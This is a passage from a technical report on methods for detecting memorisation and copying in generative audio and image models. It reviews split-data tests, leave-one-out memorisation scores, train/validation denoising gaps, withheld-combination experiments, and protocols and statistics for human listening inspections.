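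Agreement between networks trained on separate halves of the data does not show that their shared answer is correct. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained networks on artificial images for which they knew how the best denoiser should behave. The networks came close to that behaviour but kept some content that the best denoiser would have removed, because they have a built-in tendency to represent images as wave-like patterns that follow edges. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore make the same error. If both halves of a speech collection contain a hum, both networks can also learn to reproduce it.

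Comparing single outputs doesn't work for GANs. A GAN's random starting weights partly determine which output it produces from a given set of random numbers, so two GANs could learn the same distribution and still produce unrelated words from the same input. An evaluator has to compare rates instead, such as the share of outputs that contain a certain sequence of sounds. Token-predicting models allow a closer comparison, because both models can estimate the probability of the same next token in the same context.

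### Models that diverge while their test loss improves

Developers often stop training when the test loss (the loss on held-out data) reaches its minimum. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used the split-data test to check whether a model is biased towards its training examples at that point. By biased, they mean that its outputs are more similar to the training data than new samples from the same source would be.

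They trained 15 models, each on a different set of 1,024 CelebA faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. Training lasted 5,000 passes through the data. At regular checkpoints, every model generated 512 images from the same starting noise, with the same random noise added at each later step. They then compared the images for all 105 pairs of models.

At first the two models became more alike. After about 620 passes, typical pairs of images were almost identical, although the models shared no training images. The models then began to diverge, while the test loss kept falling until about pass 1,330. So for roughly the second half of the training a developer would normally consider useful, the models were getting better at removing noise from new faces but also becoming more dependent on their own training faces.

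A search for near-copies would have missed this. The team computed the usual distance ratio, with its cutoff of 1/3, which on average flagged fewer than one output in 1,000 at every checkpoint. By the test-loss minimum, some outputs had features that closely resembled those of their nearest training faces, without replicating the faces. In this report's terms, the models carried a memorised trace. The effect was uneven, since many pairs of images still looked much the same at that stage.

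Models can diverge for reasons other than their data, such as different random starting weights. To check for this, the team gave pairs of denoisers the same noisy faces, some from one model's training set and some from neither. Early in training, the two denoisers disagreed by about the same amount on both kinds of face. After their outputs began to diverge, the amount of disagreement differed between the two kinds. Random starting weights would not explain that difference, because they don't depend on which faces are in the training set. Comparing models trained on the same faces with different seeds would also show how much of the total divergence comes from chance.

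In the earlier experiment with 1,000 faces per model, the outputs resembled training images. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used almost the same number of faces, and their models' outputs matched at one checkpoint but differed later. The studies used different networks, but the comparison suggests that predicting whether a model will generalise or copy requires knowing how long it was trained as well as the size of its training set.

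### Why the test loss misses the bias

Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain the bias by the order in which networks learn features. Networks learn coarse features first, and even a small training set contains enough examples to estimate these well, so models trained on different data agree on them. They learn finer features later, and the training set may contain too few examples to estimate those reliably. The model then learns an approximation that depends on its particular training examples. If this approximation is still more accurate than leaving the finer features out, which it can be, the test loss falls.

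Two models trained on different data can grow less alike even as both improve on new data. Suppose speakers release the [t] at the end of a word audibly 30% of the time, and two models each train on ten such words. One training set contains four audible releases and the other two. Early in training, both models produce a release half the time. Later, one produces it 40% of the time and the other 20%. Both rates are closer to 30% than before, so the average loss on new recordings falls from 0.69 to 0.63 for the first model and 0.64 for the second. But the models no longer agree, because each has fitted its own ten words. With 10,000 words each, both would settle near 30% and agree again.

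To test the explanation, the team needed data for which the best possible denoiser is known. They generated sequences of 16 symbols with a tree of rules in which each symbol produces two others, four times over. For these sequences, they could compute the exact denoiser and simplified versions that ignore longer-range patterns. Networks trained on the sequences matched the simplified versions one after another, starting with the shortest patterns. They began to diverge only after reaching the longest patterns that their data could support.

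As expected, networks trained on 5,000 sequences stopped at shorter patterns and had a longer biased phase than those trained on 12,000, and with 70,000 the bias became negligible.

The team also partly covered sequences with noise and counted how many of the original symbols a network trained on 12,000 sequences could restore. When the network's outputs were least biased, it restored training sequences and unseen ones equally well. When its test loss was lowest, it restored training sequences better than unseen ones. An evaluator could run a similar test on a single audio diffusion model, provided that the training and held-out recordings came from the same random split.

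Models other than neural networks can also have this problem. The team built a simple one by spreading probability around each training sequence, with a setting for how tightly to concentrate it. At the setting with the lowest test loss, the outputs were already too close to the training data. Minimising the test loss therefore doesn't guarantee unbiased outputs, even when there is no training procedure that could go wrong.

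### Removing one example

Splitting the data shows that a model depends on its training set, but not on which examples. To measure the influence of a single example, van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, compare the probability that a model gives the example with and without it in the training set:

Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | D) − log P(xᵢ | D without xᵢ)

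Here D is the training set, xᵢ is the example and log is the natural logarithm. P is an average over several training runs, because each run gives a slightly different model. A score of 0 means removing the example doesn't change its probability, and a score of 10 means including it in training makes it about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable.

The score is highest for isolated examples. Suppose a model is trained on VOTs of 20, 22 and 60 milliseconds and places a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds around each. The recording at 20 has a score of about 0.6, because the curve around 22 still gives 20 a reasonable probability when that recording is removed. The score for the recording at 60 is about 180, since the nearest remaining curve is centred 38 milliseconds away.

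Computing the score exactly for the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST collection would take at least 60,001 training runs. Van den Burg and Williams instead divided the data randomly into ten parts and trained ten models, leaving out a different part each time. They did this for ten random divisions, so each digit was absent from the training data of 10 models and present in that of the other 90. They then compared the average probabilities the two groups of models gave the digit. The main experiments, which also covered CIFAR-10 and CelebA, took about 200 hours on one desktop graphics card, using small variational autoencoders and images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

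In one case, the log probability of an image of a digit was about −178 when the image was left out of the training set and −97 when it was included, so including it made it about 10³⁵ times as probable. The second value was about average for images of that digit, while the first made the image an extreme outlier. The same experiment showed no visible gap between the average loss on training and test data, since an average over thousands of images can hide a large effect on a few of them.

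An unusual appearance was not a reliable sign of memorisation either. Some highly memorised images stood out, but others looked like images with low memorisation scores. In CelebA, more than half of the images with the top 5% of scores had ordinary probabilities under models whose training set included them, so an evaluator who looked only for images with low probabilities under the finished model would have missed them.

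For each training image, van den Burg and Williams also divided the distance to the nearest validation image by the distance to the nearest generated image. High values suggest copying, but they did not correlate strongly with the memorisation score. One reason is that the nearest generated image depends on which outputs happen to be in the sample. Another is that a large change in probability need not produce a copy. Even a log probability of −97 corresponds to about one chance in 10⁴², so the model would practically never generate that exact image. A high memorisation score therefore shows that the model has memorised some trace of the image, but an evaluator still has to search the outputs for near-copies.

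This test can miss memorisation when the training set contains duplicates. If there are two copies of a recording, removing one leaves the other, and the score may be close to zero even if the model reproduces the recording. The evaluator should therefore remove the whole group of duplicates at once. For speech, it may also make sense to leave out all recordings of one speaker when testing whether the outputs depend on that speaker.

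There is also no general threshold for a high score. The median score for CIFAR-10 was 97, higher than the maximum of about 80 in the MNIST experiment above. The scores are useful for ranking examples within a dataset and for comparing models trained on the same data, but not for comparing datasets. The formula also requires a model that can estimate the probability of a given example, which GANs can't do. With a GAN, the evaluator would have to count how often a feature appears in the outputs with and without the example in the training data.

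### A cheaper comparison of training and validation error

Kaiser and Kollmann measure dependence on the training data without leaving anything out and retraining. They add the same amount of noise to training and validation images, have the model remove it, and compare the errors:

G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

L_val and L_train are the mean squared errors on validation and training images at noise level σ. If L_val is 0.050 and L_train is 0.040, G is 0.25, meaning the error is 25% higher on unseen images than on training images.

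They applied this to existing ImageNet models and to existing and newly trained models for two small image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels and much smaller at either end. With very strong noise, the best guess is close to the average of the training data, whatever the original image. With very weak noise, the image is almost clean, so even an imperfect denoiser does well on both kinds. At intermediate levels, the noisy image contains enough information to tell which training images are nearby, so a model that has learned their individual positions has an advantage.

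They reproduced this pattern using their blurred version of the optimal denoiser and points on a circle, assigned alternately to training and validation. Increasing the blur or placing more training points on the circle made the gap smaller. The gap was zero at the training points and largest halfway between them.

In real models, the gap was also larger for smaller datasets. The error on validation images eventually began to rise at some noise levels while the error on training images kept falling.

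In one retraining experiment, they automatically sorted the CIFAR-10 images into different numbers of classes and trained models that received the class as an input. The gap grew with more classes, especially at higher noise levels. Each class then contained fewer images, so the model had fewer examples to average over for each input. For models that take prompts, the extreme case is when each prompt belongs to a single example.

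A gap doesn't mean that the model copies, because it only shows how well the denoiser restores noisy training images. Generation starts from pure noise and may never pass through a state resembling one of those images. Kaiser and Kollmann checked this by taking the denoiser's guesses partway through generation and comparing each with its 20 nearest images in the training and validation sets. The guesses made during generation differed from those made from noisy real images. They were somewhat closer to the training set, and this bias grew with longer training and larger models, but their similarity to the validation set did not fall. It is still unclear how this bias relates to copying in the finished images.

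The absence of a gap is also weak evidence, as the MNIST digit shows, and whether a gap appears depends on which error is measured. Marion and Wu compared outputs with training and test images using the Fréchet distance and another measure of the difference between distributions. The distances to the two sets stayed nearly equal even as their model went from generating new images to copying training images. This is because if the training and test sets are only 0.1 apart, the distances from the outputs to the two sets can't differ by more than 0.1. An evaluator should therefore measure the gap in the denoising error on individual examples.

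### Withholding a combination

To test whether a model can produce new combinations, an evaluator can leave one combination out of the training data but keep its parts. If the model still produces it, the model can't have copied the combination from a training example. It is difficult to make sure that the combination is absent from the data and that an artifact can't imitate it.

Beguš (2020), in *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested a network on reduplication, in which a language repeats part of a word to add meaning. The simple kind tested here repeats the first syllable, so "pali" becomes "papali". Reduplication is a demanding test because the added syllable has to match the word. A network that had only learned that "pa" and "ta" can precede other syllables might produce "pasali", but nothing it had learned would lead it to produce "sasali".

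The training data were 996 recordings of made-up words, read by one speaker of American English. Words starting with any of nine consonants occurred both with and without reduplication, but words starting with [s] occurred only without it, in 132 recordings of 27 words. Beguš also left out words starting with "ti", "tu" or "ki", because the puff of air in them resembles an [s].

The network was a GAN of the same type as the one that Beguš and colleagues later trained on sperm whale codas, with a third network that recovers a code from the sound. Here the code had only two values, and nothing in the data told the network which words belonged together. It nevertheless linked the code to reduplication:

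| Code | Reduplicated outputs, of 100 |
|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 22 |
| [0, 1] | 60 |
| [5, 0] | 2 |
| [0, 5] | 87 |

Only the first two codes occurred in training. The other two go far beyond that range, which made the effect much stronger.

Beguš then changed the code gradually while keeping the other inputs fixed. In 45 of 100 series, the output changed from a plain word to a reduplicated one, and in about 25 of those the rest of the word stayed the same. Such matches would be rare if the network had merely linked one code to a list of plain words and the other to a list of reduplicated words.

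For the main test, Beguš labelled 1,000 outputs and used a regression to find the input number most closely linked to [s]. With this number set to 7 and the code set to [0, 7.25], about 33 of 100 outputs were reduplicated words with [s], including one that sounded like "sasiru". The other outputs were reduplicated words with different consonants or plain words with [s]. None of them had an added syllable that started with a clearly different consonant from the word itself. The same speaker also recorded some reduplicated [s] words that were not used in training, and their spectrograms looked similar to those of the generated words.

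This is good evidence against copying, because no training word contained two [s] sounds. It is less clear how general the ability is. In a second experiment, an ordinary WaveGAN without the third network produced one word with two [s] sounds in 100 outputs at one setting and four in 100 at another. The pressure to produce informative outputs may explain the first network's higher rate, but with only one trained model of each type, the random seed could also explain the difference.

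The extreme inputs could also have effects that the network never learned from data, because the input linked to [s] stayed between −1 and 1 during training but was later set to 7. That setting might add hiss to any consonant near the start of a word, which would turn both copies of the consonant in a reduplicated word into [s] even if the network had no general rule for copying a new sound. Training the same network only on plain words and applying the same [s] setting would show whether the second [s] can appear without any reduplication to learn from. Repeating the original experiment with another withheld consonant, such as [m], would show whether the result depends on the loud hiss of [s].

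Beguš also made all the annotations. Reduplication is easy to hear, but deciding whether a noisy consonant counts as [s] takes more judgment. The reported 33% would be more convincing if other listeners had labelled the outputs without knowing the settings.

*CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (Beguš, 2020) reports that a network trained on eight words, among them "suit" and "dark", produced an output that sounded like "start", although no training word contained [st]. Nobody had chosen this combination in advance, so the output did not test a prediction, and a few of the many unclear outputs may resemble real words by chance. *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* (Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš, 2025) makes recombination more plausible, because it found that a similar network shared representations of individual sounds across words instead of storing every word separately.

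### When models extrapolate and when they return the nearest case

The most systematic tests with withheld data use image models. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion models from scratch on 64-by-64-pixel images of simple shapes. Each model received an exact instruction, such as a circle's radius, and a program measured whether the output followed it. The researchers chose which values appeared in training, then asked the models for values between them and outside their range.

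The table compares the models with a rule that always returns the nearest training value. The figures are averages over three random seeds, or ten for rotation:

| Feature | Values in training | Accuracy between training values | Accuracy outside the range | Nearest-value rule, outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% | 7.1% |
| Position | A central square | 97.4% | 29.7% | 0% |
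| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% | 11.2% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | Not applicable | 52.5% | 0% |

The scores between training values are less impressive when compared with a rule that always picks the nearest training value. For position and rotation, this rule would also score 100%, because the training values are so close together that the nearest one is within the permitted error. For size, it would score about 70%. Without this comparison, the scores can't show whether a model has learned anything beyond its nearest training case.

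Outside the training range, the models did better than the rule, but only over a short distance. Every model drew correct circles up to a radius of 24, four pixels above the training maximum, and failed from 27 upwards. At the small end, they succeeded at 3 and failed at 1. When asked for positions too far from the centre, they sometimes drew several circles instead of one. The distance at which a model fails is more informative than the 51.5% average, which depends on how many distant values the team included in the size test set, which stopped at a radius of 30.

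The way the radius was given to the model greatly affected accuracy. The default method fed the number in directly, which preserves the order of the values. When the team encoded the radius as a set of waves instead, accuracy outside the range fell to 7.1%, the same score as the nearest-value rule. That rule gets only one of the 14 outside values right, a radius of 21, because a circle with a radius of 20 is close enough to pass. The matching score suggests that the model followed the same rule, but a model that drew something else for the other 13 values would also score 7.1%, so an evaluator has to look at the errors to tell which happened.

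Rotation was the easiest feature to extrapolate. The instruction contained the sine and cosine of the angle, so 359° and 0° were close together, and no test angle outside the training range was more than 45° from it. But results varied greatly between seeds. Of ten models trained on the same data, four had an average error below 2° across the angles outside the range, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three made errors above 30° near 0°. A researcher who trained only one model could have concluded either that diffusion models extrapolate rotation almost perfectly or that they fail badly. Results from any single trained network, including the one in the reduplication experiment, have the same uncertainty.

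Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference outside the training range for any of the four features. The team also trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 possible combinations of four shapes and eight colours. With the total number of images fixed, models trained on more combinations were more accurate on the missing ones. Adding more images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. With 24 combinations and 10,000 images, the models got both shape and colour right for every missing combination.

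In a related experiment with about 15,000 images, accuracy was around 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. The reduplication data was also varied, in that nine of the ten initial consonants occurred in reduplicated words. The tenth, [s], occurred only in plain words, so the network had no example of it being reduplicated.

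Variety didn't help with every pair of features. When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with the number of objects, shape accuracy on missing combinations was 10% even after training on a nominal 75% of the combinations. Most of these outputs contained touching objects, which the measuring program merged into one and counted as the wrong shape. The touching was an error, since the training images kept the objects apart, but the low score doesn't show that the models failed to learn the shapes.

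Asking a model for one value outside its training range could also make the model less accurate on features that stayed within theirs. In models trained on position and size, requesting a position outside the range reduced accuracy on sizes within the range from nearly 100% to 8.9%, but requesting a size outside the range did not affect position. Evaluators who test one input at an extreme value should therefore check the rest of the output too.

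### Costs and larger models

The cost of these checks depends mainly on how many times the model has to be trained:

| Check | Training runs | Scale in the studies above |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | At least two | 15 models with 1,024 faces each |
| Removing examples, in ten parts | 100 per dataset and model type | About 200 hours on one graphics card for the main results |
| Training and validation error | None beyond the original | Existing ImageNet models |
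| Withheld combination | Several per combination | Three to ten seeds for most features, usually on one graphics card each |

Only comparing training and validation error is practical for most large models. If a model takes a week to train, 100 runs on the same hardware would take almost two years. Evaluators can reduce the computation by removing a few chosen groups of examples, such as one speaker or all recordings of a certain word, or by training smaller versions of the model.

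Training on half the data may exaggerate how much a model depends on its particular examples. The model has fewer examples to learn from, and if it trains for the same number of steps, it also passes over each one twice as often. Matching the number of passes removes the extra repetition, but the model still has fewer examples. So if two models trained on separate halves agree, the full model probably depends little on its particular examples, but if they disagree, the full model may still depend little on them.

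Marion and Wu found it hard to set up an experiment in which a model first produces good new images and later memorises its training images within a practical training time. A model trained on few images memorises them quickly and never produces good new ones, while a model trained on many doesn't memorise them in that time. They therefore used at most 16,384 images, and they say it is not entirely clear that all their findings hold for larger models and datasets.

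Two 2025 studies, by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues, showed that the number of training steps before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. As a rough extrapolation, if memorisation began after 10,000 steps with 2,048 examples, it would begin after about 490 million steps with 100 million examples, provided that nothing else changed. In both cases the model would have made the same number of passes over each example. But if a recording appears 100 times in the collection, the model trains on it 100 times as often as on the others, so a large model could still memorise it.

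The amount of training data and the size of the model may have opposite effects on biased outputs. The bias that Garnier-Brun and colleagues measured shrank with more data, but the gap that Kaiser and Kollmann measured grew with larger models. Commercial models are larger and use more data, so small experiments can't predict which effect will dominate. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did not test large models, and their measures would also miss outputs that match a training example only in meaning.

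Sethi and colleagues repeated their extrapolation tests with a model about 14 times as large, which helped with some features at most. Average accuracy outside the training range rose from 52.5% to 72.1% for the number of circles and from 29.7% to 42.5% for position, but fell slightly for size and rotation. Even the improvements could be due to chance, because most features were tested with three seeds and the results varied widely between seeds.

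They also gave similar tasks to eight existing text-to-image models. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. The difficulties are therefore not confined to tiny models, though their causes may differ. Nobody had controlled which sizes and numbers appeared in the existing models' training data, so a correct image could have come from a familiar example. Some errors could also have come from misunderstood prompts.

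## What human inspection can and cannot establish

Most large models are too expensive to retrain, but anyone can listen to their outputs. Most of the earlier checks also involved listening, for example to confirm TANGO's near-copies and to count reduplicated words. People notice things that no descriptor measures, but what their judgments can show depends on the question they answered.

### Realism, transcription and copying

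Evaluators give people three quite different tasks:

| Task | What the judge needs | What the answer can support |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an output is intelligible or sounds real | The output | The outputs resemble their source |
| Write down its words or sounds | The output and skill in transcription | A certain word or sequence occurs in the outputs |
| Decide whether it copies a given example | The output and the example | The output is a near-copy of that example |

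Human inspection does not show that an output is new. A listener can report that a clip contains "scan", but only a search of the training set can show whether a recording there already contained it. High realism and good quality scores are not evidence of novelty.

Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* that "naturalness" is underspecified, because impressions of it depend on the context and the listener. They ask researchers to report the exact question they asked listeners, along with the number of listeners, samples and ratings per sample. They also warn against comparing average ratings from separate listening tests, because the tests differ in too many ways.

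### An inspection protocol

A reasonable protocol has five steps:

1. Write down the question and the possible answers, including "cannot tell", before anyone listens.
2. Draw outputs at random and mix in held-out recordings, passed through the model's decoder if it has one. For questions about copying, add planted copies.
3. Match the clips in loudness, length and file format, shuffle them, and hide where each one came from.
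4. Have at least three qualified people judge every clip independently.
5. Report every answer, including "cannot tell", and how well the judges agreed.

The held-out recordings are essential because people misjudge real sound too. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game, who heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or fake. The players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, which came from 138 speech systems, but also called about 36% of the real recordings fake. If the game had contained only fakes, a player who called every clip fake would have scored 100%.

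In a similar game in 2021, players judged fakes about as accurately but misjudged only 27% of the real recordings. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of real speech. They may be right, but the two studies used different real recordings, which could explain some of the change.

A "cannot tell" option keeps guesses out of the results, but evaluators then have to say how they count it. In *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), 308 listeners heard pairs of one human song and one song from Suno's generator. They could choose either song as the generated one, or answer "both", "neither" or "cannot tell". Only 57% of answers chose one song, and 60% of those were correct, so listeners identified the generated song in about a third of all cases.

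The listeners' accuracy also depended on how similar the paired clips sounded. It was 53% for random pairs, no better than guessing, and 66% for pairs that sounded alike. An evaluator who wants listeners to notice small differences should therefore pair each output with a similar real recording.

Defining the categories in advance matters most for copying, because definitions of it differ, as GEMA's and Suno's did. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for how much a piece must be altered to count as new.

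### Correcting agreement for chance

Two judges who answer "not a copy" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of clips on which the judges agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

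Suppose two judges examine 100 outputs. Both answer "copy" for 10 and "not a copy" for 80. They disagree about the other 10, with each judge answering "copy" for five of them. Pₒ is then 0.90. Each judge answers "copy" 15% of the time, so chance alone would make them agree on "copy" for 0.15² = 2.25% of outputs and on "not a copy" for 0.85² = 72.25%. Pₑ is therefore 0.745, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

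Now suppose they still disagree about 10 outputs in the same way, but both answer "not a copy" for the other 90. They agree 90% of the time, as before, but kappa falls to −0.05, because they never both call the same output a copy. When copies are rare, percentage agreement alone is nearly meaningless.

"Cannot tell" counts as a third category. For three or more judges, researchers often use a related measure, Fleiss's kappa. Neither measure shows that the judges are right. If a decoder adds a click that every judge hears as a [t], the judges will agree perfectly on the wrong transcription.

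### A phonetician's transcriptions

Transcription is the most useful task for claims about new words. One of the better examples is in *Articulation GAN*, by Beguš, Zhou and colleagues (2022). Their network, ArticulationGAN, generates movements of the lips, tongue and jaw instead of sound, and a separate, pretrained model converts the movements into speech. They trained ArticulationGAN on recordings of eight English words: "ask", "dark", "year", "water", "wash", "rag", "oily" and "greasy". For comparison, they trained an ordinary WaveGAN on the same words.

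They then hired a trained phonetician, who was not a co-author, to transcribe 200 random outputs from each network:

| Transcription | WaveGAN | ArticulationGAN |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight training words | 87 (44%) | 33 (17%) |
| Another word or sequence of sounds | 87 (44%) | 110 (55%) |
| Unintelligible | 26 (13%) | 57 (29%) |

The team calls the outputs in the second row "innovative". They make up 77% of ArticulationGAN's intelligible outputs and 50% of WaveGAN's.

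Hiring an outsider and sampling at random make these counts more credible than a few examples chosen by the researchers. However, "innovative" here means only that the phonetician could write the output down and that it was not a training word, so a badly pronounced "greasy" could qualify. A worse network might therefore seem more innovative, and ArticulationGAN did produce about twice as many unintelligible outputs. Beguš and colleagues acknowledge that the table probably overstates how many outputs were easy to understand.

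Mixing real recordings of the eight words in with the outputs would have provided a baseline for transcription errors. If the phonetician had transcribed 10% of the recordings as something else, listening errors could explain a similar share of the innovative outputs. Only one person transcribed the outputs, so agreement between transcribers is unknown. The two networks differed in training as well as design, since WaveGAN processed about 1.6 times as many training examples.

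People tend to turn unclear speech into words they know, as automatic transcribers do. One ArticulationGAN output sounded like "fast", which the team describes as acoustically close to the training word "ask". A little noise before the vowel and an unclear final consonant might be enough to make "ask" sound like "fast". Asking listeners to transcribe the individual sounds before naming a word would reduce this problem, as would including made-up words among the real recordings.

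"Fast" also shows why transcription has to come with a search of all the training data. Neither "fast" nor "coffee", another output, is among the eight words, but both occur in the recordings used to train the model that turns movements into speech. That model could have made these words easier to produce. "Greasy", by contrast, was one of the eight words but did not occur in those recordings, so the network must have found movements that made the speech model produce it anyway.

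Transcriptions can also show how a model's design affects its output. ArticulationGAN produced words starting with [w] more often than expected from its training data, while WaveGAN did not. The team suggests that the lip movements for [w] are easier to learn.

### Experts and synthetic whale codas

Judging realism is harder when the sounds are not human. *WhAM* (Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the music generator VampNet to sperm whale codas, using about 10,000 recordings. The resulting model, also called WhAM, turns an input sound into a coda-like version. Five experts with 3 to 20 years' experience of whale recordings tried to recognise its outputs.

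The experts first listened to 30 pairs, each consisting of a real coda and a synthetic one that WhAM had made from it. They picked out the synthetic coda 81% of the time. When they repeated the test with spectrograms, they were right 83% of the time. The average rose only slightly, but individual scores changed much more: one expert improved from 66% to 93% and another fell from 83% to 66%. The second test used the same pairs, so practice may also have helped.

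Fleiss's kappa was only 0.41 in both tests, but it would be about 0.38 if five people were each right 81% of the time and made their mistakes independently, provided that the synthetic coda came first in half the pairs. The experts apparently made different mistakes, and few codas can have fooled all of them.

They also classified 25 single clips as natural or synthetic. They recognised 75% of the codas that WhAM had made from walrus sounds, but called 36% of the natural codas synthetic. The 75% alone would therefore make them seem better at telling the two apart than they were.

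Some of the clues experts mentioned had little to do with whales, such as unrealistic background noise and clicks that started and stopped too abruptly. To support a claim about the whale sounds themselves, the evaluator would have to give real and synthetic clips the same background.

A model could also get a perfect score on the paired test by copying. If WhAM had returned each real coda unchanged, the experts could only have guessed, and their accuracy would have fallen to 50%. Paradise and colleagues used the test to measure realism, which it does well, but it does not show that WhAM's codas are new.

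### Recognising a copy next to its source

People are more reliable when they can compare an output directly with its suspected source. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) studied images in which Stable Diffusion had copied only part of a product photograph, such as the background or the person wearing a T-shirt. Seventy volunteers looked at a source photograph and two outputs from the same prompt, then said whether the first output, the second, both or neither contained copied elements.

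The volunteers' answers supported the team's labels, including for copies that automatic measures had often missed. The comparison was fair because both outputs came from the same prompt and would usually show the same kind of product. But the researchers had already found the source photographs, so the study shows only that people can confirm a partial copy, and doesn't establish whether they could have found it themselves.

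Listeners also agree better on specific musical features than on overall similarity. In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 83 musically experienced people heard a reference and two other excerpts. They chose the excerpt that matched the reference, or "neither", separately for melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre. The instructions avoided words such as "plagiarism" and "copy", and easy control cases helped identify people who had misunderstood the task.

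Judges agreed most about melody, with a kappa of about 0.60, and less about harmony and timbre. These figures come from cover versions, known plagiarism cases and similar material, so judges might agree less about randomly chosen outputs. For clips generated by Stable Audio Open, kappa was at most 0.19, and the most common answer was "neither". The team thinks that artifacts from the way it generated these clips made them hard to compare. It also points out that similarity alone cannot show whether a model memorised a recording.

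Researchers can easily lose that distinction when they turn listening results into a threshold. *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) tested whether people agreed with the similarity scores from CLAP and from CLMR, another network trained on music. In each trial, listeners heard three-second clips from VampNet's training music, a target and two others, and chose which of the two was more like the target.

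Listeners mostly agreed with the networks' similarity scores. The published version by Barnett and colleagues reports that they preferred clips from the most similar group to less similar ones 97.4% of the time for CLAP and 93.2% for CLMR. Agreement dropped to 73% and 72% for the two middle groups, whose scores were closer together. The results come from about 900 answers for each network but only 15 target clips, so other music could give different figures.

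The team then used a score of 0.875, the centre of CLMR's top group, as a threshold for 10,000 VampNet outputs. For 32% of the outputs, at least one training clip reached that score. In the longer preprint, the team interprets such a match as a sign that a few songs had strongly influenced the output.

The listening test does not support this step. Listeners heard no generated music, and they had to pick one of two clips even if neither was close to the target. The preprint also contains a rough baseline that makes the 32% less striking. For real training clips, the fifth-closest match averaged 0.872, while for VampNet's outputs even the closest match averaged only 0.846. Some of the real matches may have come from the same song, so a proper baseline would need held-out songs. Still, a score of 0.875 seems quite ordinary for real music.

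Recognising a voice in a model's output is weak evidence of copying, because a model can imitate a speaker convincingly while producing sentences that the person never recorded. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time.

### Memory and unreviewed outputs

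Without a search, a judge would have to compare each output with the training set from memory. VampNet's training set contains about 795,000 songs. At three minutes each, playing them all once without a break would take four and a half years.

People don't remember sounds particularly well either. Ahmad, Tremblay and colleagues (2023), in *A conceptual–perceptual distinctiveness processing account of the superior recognition memory of pictures*, found that people recognised pictures better than everyday sounds, even when the sounds had written labels or when people had to reject a new example of a familiar category, such as a different dog's bark. One explanation is that people remember what kind of sound they heard but lose the details they would need to recognise a near-copy.

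People are worse at recognising an example when they have seen many similar ones, even for pictures. Ahmad and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people viewed 2,912 images and then picked the one they had seen from a pair. They were right 96% of the time when the other image belonged to a new category, but only 76% when they had already seen 64 images from its category. A speech collection can contain hundreds of recordings of one word, so a listener's failure to remember a clip is almost no evidence that it is new, although a famous song may be an exception.

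Reviewing only the outputs that a search has flagged avoids the memory problem but does not show how many copies the search missed, as in the audits of TANGO and MixAudio. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compared 2,500 generated images per model with 2,500 images by human artists. It flagged any output more similar to a human image than 99% of independent human works in the same style were to each other. Inspection helped reject false alarms, such as five outputs flagged for resembling a religious scene by Correggio that shared its Renaissance colours and textures but not its composition or subject. The audit found no credible copies, but it could reveal little about any copies that scored below the threshold.

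Judges can estimate how many copies a search missed by also checking a random sample of the outputs it did not flag. Suppose a search flags 100 of 10,000 outputs, and judges confirm that five are copies. They also compare 300 randomly chosen unflagged outputs thoroughly with the training set and find no copies. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the 9,900 unflagged outputs, or about 99, could still be copies, so the five confirmed copies could be a small fraction of the total.

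### How many outputs to inspect

The 1% in that example comes from a simple calculation. If a model copies at a rate p and the outputs are independent, the chance of finding no copies among n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For 3,000 random outputs without a copy:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

Even if inspectors find no copies in a sample of 3,000 outputs, the true rate could still be one copy in every 1,000. At that rate, a service that generates a million clips a day would produce 1,000 copies a day.

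If judges find two copies among the 3,000, the best estimate of the copying rate is 0.067%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Cooper and colleagues mention for paired listening tests, gives a 95% interval of about 0.008% to 0.24%. A sample of this size would contain two or more copies only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit. The upper limit is about 30 times the lower one, so finding two copies establishes that copying happens but gives only a vague idea of how often.

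Finding very rare copies by listening alone quickly becomes impractical:

| Copying rate | Chance of a copy among 3,000 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance | Time to play them, at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | About 30,000 | 83 hours |
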